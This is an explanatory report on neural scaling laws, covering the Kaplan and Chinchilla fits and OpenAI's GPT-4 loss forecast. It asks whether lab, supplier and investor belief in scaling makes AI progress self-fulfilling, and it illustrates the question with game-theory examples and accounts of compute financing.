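# Neural scaling laws as a self-fulfilling plan for AI labs

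## What scaling laws predict, and what a belief in them could make true

Neural scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set in 2020, for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They found that error falls by about the same proportion each time computing power doubles. This pattern held over such a wide range that the companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier labs, extrapolated from it. They have since spent heavily because they expect larger training runs to produce better models.

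The expectation of further progress may be part of what keeps AI advancing. If labs, chip makers and investors all expect progress to continue, they fund it, and the funding produces the progress they expected. A sceptic can reply that the labs have found a real regularity and are acting on it, as a farmer plants by the seasons. Both can be right, because "scaling" has two meanings. It can refer to the relation between computing power and error, which people's beliefs cannot change, or to the year-by-year growth of AI, which depends on how much people decide to spend.

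### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random. In the stage labs call pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's prediction on a passage of real text with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, no human has to label anything, because the next item in a sequence serves as the answer.

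Loss is the score that goes down during pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of it. Researchers use text that they kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot do well by memorising. The average is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". It depends on the test text and on how the software cuts text into tokens, so you cannot tell which of two models is better by comparing a loss of 0.8 on computer code with a loss of 2 on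 web pages.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens once needs about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A lab can increase compute by making the model bigger or by training it on more text. Both require more chips, electricity or time, so the relation between compute and loss interests even people who have never trained a model.

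### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they split each compute budget in the best way between model size and data, the loss followed

L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>a</sup>, with a ≈ 0.050

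where L is the loss, C is the compute and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant that comes out of the fit. This is a power law. Drawn with logarithmic scales on both axes it is a straight line, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, notes in a recent explainer, and straight lines are easy to extend.

The constant C<sub>0</sub> depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning, but the exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k<sup>−0.05</sup>. For k = 10 that is 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss requires k<sup>−0.05</sup> = 1/2, so k = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million times the compute.

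The equation contains no years. To get years you have to add an assumption about how fast compute grows, and the answer then depends almost entirely on the assumption. Here are two, chosen for illustration:

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls to | Years, if compute grows 4.5× a year | Years, if compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 79% | 3.1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 4.6 | 17 |
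| 1,048,576 | 50% | 9.2 | 34 |

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people are wrong to marvel at these curves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* presents his reading of the 2020 graphs, in which the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. He sees this as extreme diminishing returns, which the logarithmic axes make hard to see. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the relation holds over many orders of magnitude but is "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

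The arithmetic is right, but whether this is a bad bargain depends on what a small drop in loss is worth, which the loss does not measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models on one fixed test set. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pretraining does not account for all of the improvement, since labs follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and is not reflected in pretraining loss. Still, the two models differ in ability far more than a 23% difference in loss would lead anyone to expect.

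Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as loss falls. The weak hypothesis would be refuted if the curve flattened. They argue that no test could refute the strong hypothesis as stated, because its proponents don't specify which abilities will appear or when. Investors are paying for abilities, so a belief in scaling strong enough to attract their money always includes more than Kaplan and colleagues measured.

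The simple formula also omits a floor on the loss, which matters for any forecast. Text is not perfectly predictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data and left the floor out. Later fits usually add it as a constant. With a floor, halving the total loss takes more than a million times the compute, and if the floor is above half the present loss, no amount of compute can halve it.

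The formula's other omission works in the labs' favour, because it holds the training recipe fixed and recipes improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations. Better data was worth 12 times the compute, and better model designs another 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times the compute. These were small runs, up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, scored on fairly easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han suspect that the data gains shrink for larger models. But there is also evidence of such gains at the frontier. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Jared Kaplan and is now chief architect at Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10<sup>26</sup>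 FLOP to train, and many took far less. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the figure, in remarks reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### A law without dates and a trend with them

The 2020 formula, which this report calls the scaling law, predicts roughly what loss a model will reach if someone trains it with a given recipe and amount of compute. Because the prediction is conditional, it would remain true even if every lab closed.

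The scaling trend is the growth, over calendar time, in the compute that labs use and the capability of their models. The part that comes from compute continues only as long as someone pays for chips each year. The rest comes from better training methods, which also cost money, in salaries and experimental runs.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen at an uneven rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the evaluation organisation METR, fits lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on the pretraining loss of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and that the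 larger GPT-4.5 was the exception to this slow progress.

The scaling law may not have failed during the three years when the trend stalled before recovering. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI did not manage to scale up its pretraining in those years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the trend stalled only because the larger runs needed to continue it did not happen. This is one outsider's reconstruction, and the graph itself may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. The plot Raschka asks for, with training compute along the bottom instead of dates, would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it.

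People usually compare scaling laws to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. The doubling continued for decades, and many people have credited the prediction with some of that, since chip companies planned around it and eventually wrote it into a shared industry roadmap. Despite its name, Moore's law belongs with the scaling trend, because it is a prediction about what will happen by a certain year and could only come true if companies kept building better factories. Moore offered no equivalent of Kaplan's formula, such as a rule for how much chip density a given investment would buy.

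### What counts as self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and the bank fails by the end of the next day. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return.

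The scaling law doesn't depend on what people believe about it. If the whole industry had believed in 2020 that the exponent was 0.02, a training run with a given recipe and amount of compute would still have ended at the same loss. The trend over time depends more on belief, because an industry that believed in 0.02 would probably have ordered fewer chips.

Merton's strict definition fits the AI case badly, though. It requires "a false definition of the situation" at the start, such as the rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent. The labs started from a measured regularity that has held up well. And the belief that frontier models will keep improving at a certain pace is hardly true or false when people form it, because its truth depends on what they do next.

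Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, loosens the requirement to a belief that is false or arbitrary, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. We can test whether a belief is arbitrary by asking whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. But Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, and they know it, so Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Lab executives know that progress depends on their budgets, so this condition would exclude many of them too.

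A still looser definition suits scaling. A belief is self-fulfilling if it causes actions that make it true, or truer than it would otherwise have been. It need not begin as false, nobody has to be fooled, and it can be fulfilled to a greater or lesser degree. This definition also covers ordinary plans, such as expecting to eat at eight and therefore starting to cook at seven. Scaling is a more interesting case because no lab can carry out the plan alone. It depends on chip makers, power companies and lenders who act on their own expectations, and, as in the bank queue, each one's move gives the next a reason to follow.

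Merton's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies still applies when the term is used more loosely. Once a prophecy has come true, the prophet cites events as proof of having been right all along. Compute has risen for years because companies kept buying more of it, so anyone who cites that rise as evidence that AI progress follows a law of nature is making this mistake.

### From the curve to the budget and back

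None of this looked likely at the outset. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, one of the earliest and loudest believers in the curves, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that the decade would depend on "what investments are made into scaling". Gwern also thought that few organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. The curves already existed, and what was missing was a shared belief in them. If that belief now helps to sustain the trend, it has to do so through a chain of this kind:

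1. Researchers fit a curve to training runs they have already done and extend it to amounts of compute that nobody has yet used.
2. A lab's leaders take from the curve what a run ten or a hundred times larger should achieve, and budget for it.
3. Chip makers, data-centre builders, investors and rival labs learn of the budget, or guess at it, and commit money of their own.
4. The chips arrive, and the lab trains a larger model than it could otherwise have trained.
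5. The larger model's loss adds a new point to the graph.
6. If the point lies near the line, people trust the line more, and the next budget is easier to approve.

Belief can strongly affect most of these steps, but it has no influence on the loss measured at the new point. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that nobody has established why the loss follows a power law, so theory can't guarantee the result in advance either. The line is an empirical fit, and the only way to find out whether it holds at ten times the compute is to pay for a training run of that size. The people who believe in the curve therefore fund experiments that could refute it, unlike the depositors in Merton's bank.

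## How a fitted curve becomes a spending plan

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a lab can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once, and that it often knows its compute budget in advance from the number of chips it has and how long it can use them. Its researchers have to choose the model's size, the amount of text and many smaller settings before the run starts, and a bad choice can waste most of the money.

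AI labs first train a series of small models with the recipe they plan to use for the large one. They fit a curve to the final losses and extend it to the budget they have or hope to get. They use the curve to work out how large the model should be, how much text it needs and what loss to expect, then take that forecast to the people who control the money. If those people agree, the lab trains the large model and compares its loss with the forecast. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) are long obsolete, but the labs described how they planned them.

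### Dividing a fixed budget

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the size of its model therefore has to halve the text. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the optimum in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the final losses:

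L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28

E is the irreducible loss, which Kaplan and colleagues left out in 2020. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from its limited training text.

Take the budget that DeepMind had spent on an earlier model, Gopher, which was 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. N times D must then equal 9.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Here is what the formula gives for four ways of splitting it:

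| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.162 | 0.095 | 1.947 |
| 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.164 | 1.938 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.052 | 0.242 | 1.984 |

The loss is lowest at about 32 billion parameters. At that point, shifting a little compute from training text to model size would lower the penalty for a small model by as much as it raised the penalty for limited text. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was close to the bottom row.

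The gap between 1.984 and 1.931 is small, but it corresponds to a large difference in compute. If a lab always splits its budget in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.154</sup>. By this formula, a lab using the best split could have reached 1.984 with 27% of Gopher's budget, so the bad split wasted nearly three quarters of the compute. By the same formula, ten times Gopher's compute, split in the best way, would lower the total loss only from 1.931 to 1.859.

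Gopher was too large because the best available advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. So OpenAI, DeepMind and others kept enlarging their models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that, for the same tenfold increase in compute, model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times.

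Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step and which labs lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and had treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a proper short run would have reached. This made short runs look less useful than they were and pushed the advice towards large models trained on little text. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the curve for the best split between model size and training text bends slightly as models grow. The mistake was expensive but hard to notice, because the oversized models still performed better than earlier ones.

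Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their curves by training a model with as much compute as Gopher had used. Their three methods estimated the best size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. (The formula gave them 40 billion; the table shows 32 billion because it uses the rounded exponents they published.) They trained the model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

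Some of that gain came from a better training algorithm and more precise storage of the parameters, rather than from the split. In a smaller but cleaner comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, about the size they recommended, and the other had 4.7 billion, about the size the 2020 curves implied. Both used the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model performed better.

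Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, even though the published formula implies more than 90 at this budget. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* attributes the mismatch to a problem with the formula's fit, not with the rule.

### Forecasting GPT-4

According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They measured loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction closely matched the final loss.

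Few people care how well a model predicts OpenAI's codebase, so the company also tried to forecast how often GPT-4 would write working programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. The average logarithm of the success rate also followed an approximate power law, which OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

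OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of those groups. Very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, and if a model never solves a problem, there is nothing to extrapolate from. The method can therefore forecast an ability that small models already have slightly, but not one that first appears in the large model. Such new abilities are a large part of what a lab hopes to get for its money.

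Extrapolation also failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also published no forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth.

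The forecast of GPT-4's loss succeeded partly because OpenAI had worked to make training predictable. The company describes a large part of the project as building training software that behaves predictably at every scale, since it could not afford to tune the settings on the full-size model. It then used the match between forecast and result as evidence that the run had gone properly. Belief in a curve can help to fulfil it in a modest way, because engineers who expect a run to match the curve will treat a miss as a fault and look for the cause. The next run is then more likely to match.

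### An argument for money

A forecast of this kind costs little compared with the training run. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) estimates that the small models behind the GPT-4 forecast took about 0.1% of the resources of the final model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for a frontier training run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. At GPT-4's ratio, the small models used to forecast a $500 million run would cost about $500,000.

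Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, calls scaling laws "a powerful tool for driving investment". They let a research team propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be worth something. But the team can't predict what the model will be able to do, and Bowman compares the lab to someone "buying a mystery box". Researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn practical tasks from a handful of examples, and only months after its release that it could reason step by step.

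Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love pretraining because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A manager who funds open-ended research may get nothing from it, he said, while buying more data and compute reliably produces a better model.

Sutskever thought this period was ending because the supply of text is finite, and he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not transform everything. He also had reason to hope it was ending, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new research and has far less money than its rivals.

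Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024) that the company's founders believed from the start that deep learning works and gets better with scale. They had a "religious level of belief" that the improvement would not stop, but learned only some years later how predictable it was. Because they had far fewer resources than DeepMind, they decided to concentrate on one approach. Once they had the measurements, Altman said, they had to "look at the scaling laws and say, we're going to keep doing this".

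The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, reads the 2020 study as a check on whether OpenAI's founding belief was justified. If this reading is right, the belief came before the curve. The study could have contradicted the belief but supported it, which gave believers evidence to show people who did not share it.

In the February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that further spending appears to bring "continuous and predictable gains", however large the sum. He also claimed that the value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and concluded that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

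The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about value. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each equal step in intelligence costs more than the last. If each step takes ten times the money, for example, a $1 billion step is followed by one that costs $10 billion and then one that costs $100 billion. Buying the next step makes sense only if the value of the steps rises about as fast as their price. Scaling laws are evidence about how spending changes a model, but they don't measure what the improvement is worth, and Altman offers no measurement of it.

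MacKenzie suggests two reasons why companies carry on despite such diminishing returns. They may expect the best model to win most of the market even if it is only slightly better, or they may hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence. MacKenzie cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres worldwide between 2025 and 2028.

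Altman's conclusion is also a prediction about investors whose money his company needs, and those who accept it help make it true. Some evidently do accept it. Bengio and colleagues report that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance, and that the laws have informed major investment decisions. It is harder to know how much the curves influenced them, because executives have every reason to present a gamble as a calculation, and these statements don't show what they would have spent without the curve.

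### Where the plan can fail

Sutskever's "low-risk" refers to technical risk. A lab can be nearly certain of the loss its model will reach and still not earn back what it spent, because customers don't pay for low loss.

Even on a simple multiple-choice test, a model with lower loss can score worse. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 30% and the most likely wrong answer 20%. A larger model gives the right answer 40%, which lowers the loss, but gives that wrong answer 45%, so it gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this probability on the wrong options as the reason such scores are so hard to forecast.

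Revenue is even less closely tied to loss. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws. In September, Peck (2026) reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that spending on AI far exceeded the income from it. The buildout was absorbing an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or electrification had.

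Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows what this means for a single lab. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that the company has committed to huge payments for computing while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it is hardly in distress. But its commitments are about six times the money it has. To pay the rest, it needs future revenue or new investors, and it can't forecast either from a loss curve.

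A forecast of the loss is most reliable near the training runs that researchers used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. They also saw the curve for the best model size bend at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

The supply of text is the more obvious limit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to runs that used less than one full pass through the available data. At a budget of about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, their projections pair a model of 520 billion parameters with 11 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. A lab that follows the projections beyond that budget has to repeat text or turn to images, video or material generated by other models,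 and the 2022 fit covers none of these. These options may work well, but the lab needs new small runs to find out.

### Budgets for more than pretraining

Labs also no longer aim only for the lowest training loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A lab with many users also has to pay for every token its model generates, and each token takes roughly 2N operations. In the table above, the 10-billion-parameter model has a loss only 0.009 higher than the 70-billion-parameter model and costs about a seventh as much to run. For a popular product, that saving is worth the slightly higher loss, so labs deliberately train small models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

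Reinforcement learning now takes a large share of the budget as well. In the 2025 interview, Patel said that pretraining had a clean power law, almost like a law of physics, and asked what relationship people should look for in a new recipe. Sutskever offered no formula but said that labs had already moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning and, going by what people said on Twitter, might be spending more compute on it than on pretraining. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute because a model has to produce very long attempts at a task and learns relatively little from each one. Sutskever suggested asking instead whether there was a more productive way to use that compute.

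Test-time compute, the compute a trained model uses while working on a problem, adds a cost that grows as the model is used more. Bengio and colleagues credit it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also say that research and development accounts for most of the compute AI companies pay for. A planner therefore has to divide chips among experiments, pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers, but the Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining.

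Altman's version of the law includes the resources used to run a model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had measured loss against training compute alone. The broader version is much easier to defend to an investor. A data centre that a lab orders for pretraining can also do reinforcement learning or answer customers' questions, so if one curve flattens, the lab can put the chips to another use. This makes the purchase safer, but the belief behind it becomes harder to refute because the lab can still say that it is scaling.

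## Why one company's scaling leads others to scale

A lab's leaders may decide to pay for a bigger model because of a loss curve, but the curve gives a rival lab no obvious reason to do the same and a power company no reason to build a substation. Those companies act on what they expect other companies to do. This expectation matters a great deal for suppliers, but less than you might think for rival labs. Two small games with invented payoffs show why.

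### Two rival labs

Suppose two labs each choose between scaling up and holding at their present size. Scaling costs 4. If both scale, each gains 5 before costs. If only one scales, it gains 9 and the other gets nothing. If both hold, each gets 3. After subtracting the cost of scaling, the payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first:

| | Lab B scales | Lab B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A scales** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
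| **Lab A holds** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B scales, Lab A gets a payoff of 1 by scaling and 0 by holding. If Lab B holds, Lab A gets 5 by scaling and 3 by holding. Lab A therefore does better by scaling, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both scale and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Lab A has to believe that scaling works, since the 5 and the 9 depend on it, but it can learn that from its own training runs. It doesn't need to know what Lab B expects, or whether Lab B knows about scaling laws. Rivalry alone can therefore keep labs scaling without a shared forecast, so the race between labs is a poor example of a self-fulfilling belief.

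With these numbers, scaling beats holding for Lab A by 2 if Lab B holds and by only 1 if Lab B scales. Lab B's spending therefore lowers Lab A's payoff and makes scaling less attractive, but scaling is still Lab A's better choice. The labs can avoid this race only if both hold, and neither will do that alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus in much this way, to mean that the company will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort.

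Real labs do not know their payoffs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about them in public. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. He explained that a lab has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. A lab with too little loses customers to competitors, and one with too much may be unable to pay for it. Anthropic therefore plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

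For a while investors seemed to share Amodei's caution. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. But OpenAI has also promoted its lead in computing to investors. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer taekim thinks that Anthropic underestimated demand and that this will probably hurt the company.

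Anthropic paid more for computing because it committed too late. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending, together with a $2.0 billion charge for the company's donation-matching programme, turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The penalty for committing late was less than $5.0 billion, because Anthropic would have spent some of that money on computing under any contract.

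Anthropic has less computing power than OpenAI but is now increasing its spending on it faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Competition between the two companies could explain this growth, but so could each having more customers than it can serve.

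### A lab and its supplier

Now take a lab and a chip maker, each deciding whether to expand. Expanding costs each of them 2, and it pays each of them 5 only if both do it. A lab that expands alone has hired staff and planned training runs for chips that never arrive. A chip maker that expands alone has a factory without a buyer. The lab's payoff comes first:

| | Chip maker expands | Chip maker waits |
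|---|---|---|
| **Lab expands** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **Lab waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its decision alone. If both expand, each gets 3, and a company that switched to waiting would get 0. If both wait, each gets 0, and a company that switched to expanding would lose 2.

Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the lab thinks the chip maker will expand with probability p, then expanding gives the lab an average payoff of

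5p − 2

and waiting gives it 0. Expanding is at least as good as waiting when p is 2/5 or more. The chip maker's calculation is the same, so each expands only if it thinks the other will with a probability of at least 0.4. In general the threshold is the cost of expanding divided by what joint expansion pays.

Suppose each company thinks the probability that the other will expand is 0.3. Both wait, which confirms their doubts. If both instead read a forecast of rapid growth in AI and raise the probability to 0.5, both expand, the growth happens, and the forecast looks accurate. The chips, costs and scaling law are the same in both cases, so the belief is arbitrary in Biggs's sense.

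Companies' beliefs can influence which outcome occurs, but only among the outcomes that the technology allows. If joint expansion paid 1 instead of 5, it would not cover the cost of 2, and both companies would wait however confident they were.

A real data centre needs more than one supplier, which makes agreement harder. Suppose a lab needs a chip maker, a builder and a power company, and expansion pays only if all three join in. If each decides independently and has a probability p of expanding, the chance that all three expand is p<sup>3</sup>. The lab needs that chance to be at least 0.4, so p has to be at least 0.74. A lab that gives each partner a 60% chance would go ahead if it needed only one of them, but not if it needed all three, since 0.6<sup>3</sup> is only 0.22. But if the three partners all plan from the same forecast, they tend to expand together or wait together. If they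 always move together, a 40% chance is enough again however many partners the lab needs, so a shared forecast helps most when the supply chain is long.

Rivalry between labs helps the suppliers too. A chip maker doesn't need any particular lab to scale, as long as some lab buys the chips. If each of four labs has an independent 30% chance of buying, and any one of them could take the whole output, the chance of finding a buyer is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. If labs scale whatever their rivals do, as in the first game, the chip maker can be even more confident. One lab's scaling leads others to scale partly because it persuades suppliers to build capacity that other labs can also use.

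Companies can also write contracts that change the payoffs. If the lab promises to pay the chip maker 1 if the lab doesn't expand, the chip maker's average payoff from expanding becomes 5p + (1 − p) − 2, and its threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The chip maker can be less confident in the lab's plans because the lab has taken on part of its risk. Much of the money in AI infrastructure moves under contracts of roughly this kind.

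### Building for models that do not exist yet

Suppliers have to commit years before anyone knows what AI models will look like, how much customers will pay for them or which lab will have the best one. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity based on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Some of the company's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A power company that builds for such a contract needs demand for its electricity to continue long after the first chips have been scrapped.

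Anthropic owns few of the data centres and chips it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies build the data centres and buy the chips, and they can borrow the money to do so because Anthropic has promised to rent both. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic's payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, its three largest cloud suppliers by minimum commitment, begin only as they deliver capacity. The builders and their lenders bear the cost until then.

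In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, so the plan relied on a forecast of much higher sales. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

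Roughly $35 billion of the debt pays for chips. Anthropic signed a five-year lease for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems from AI XPV Platform, a company set up solely to borrow money, buy the TPU racks and repay its lenders from Anthropic's rent. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion. They are paying it out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the racks sold.

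Broadcom, which supplies the chips, also promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors in the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected, demanded 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on a $24 billion part that Broadcom supports. The unprotected investors are also last in line for repayment, which accounts for some of the difference, so Broadcom's support is worth at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

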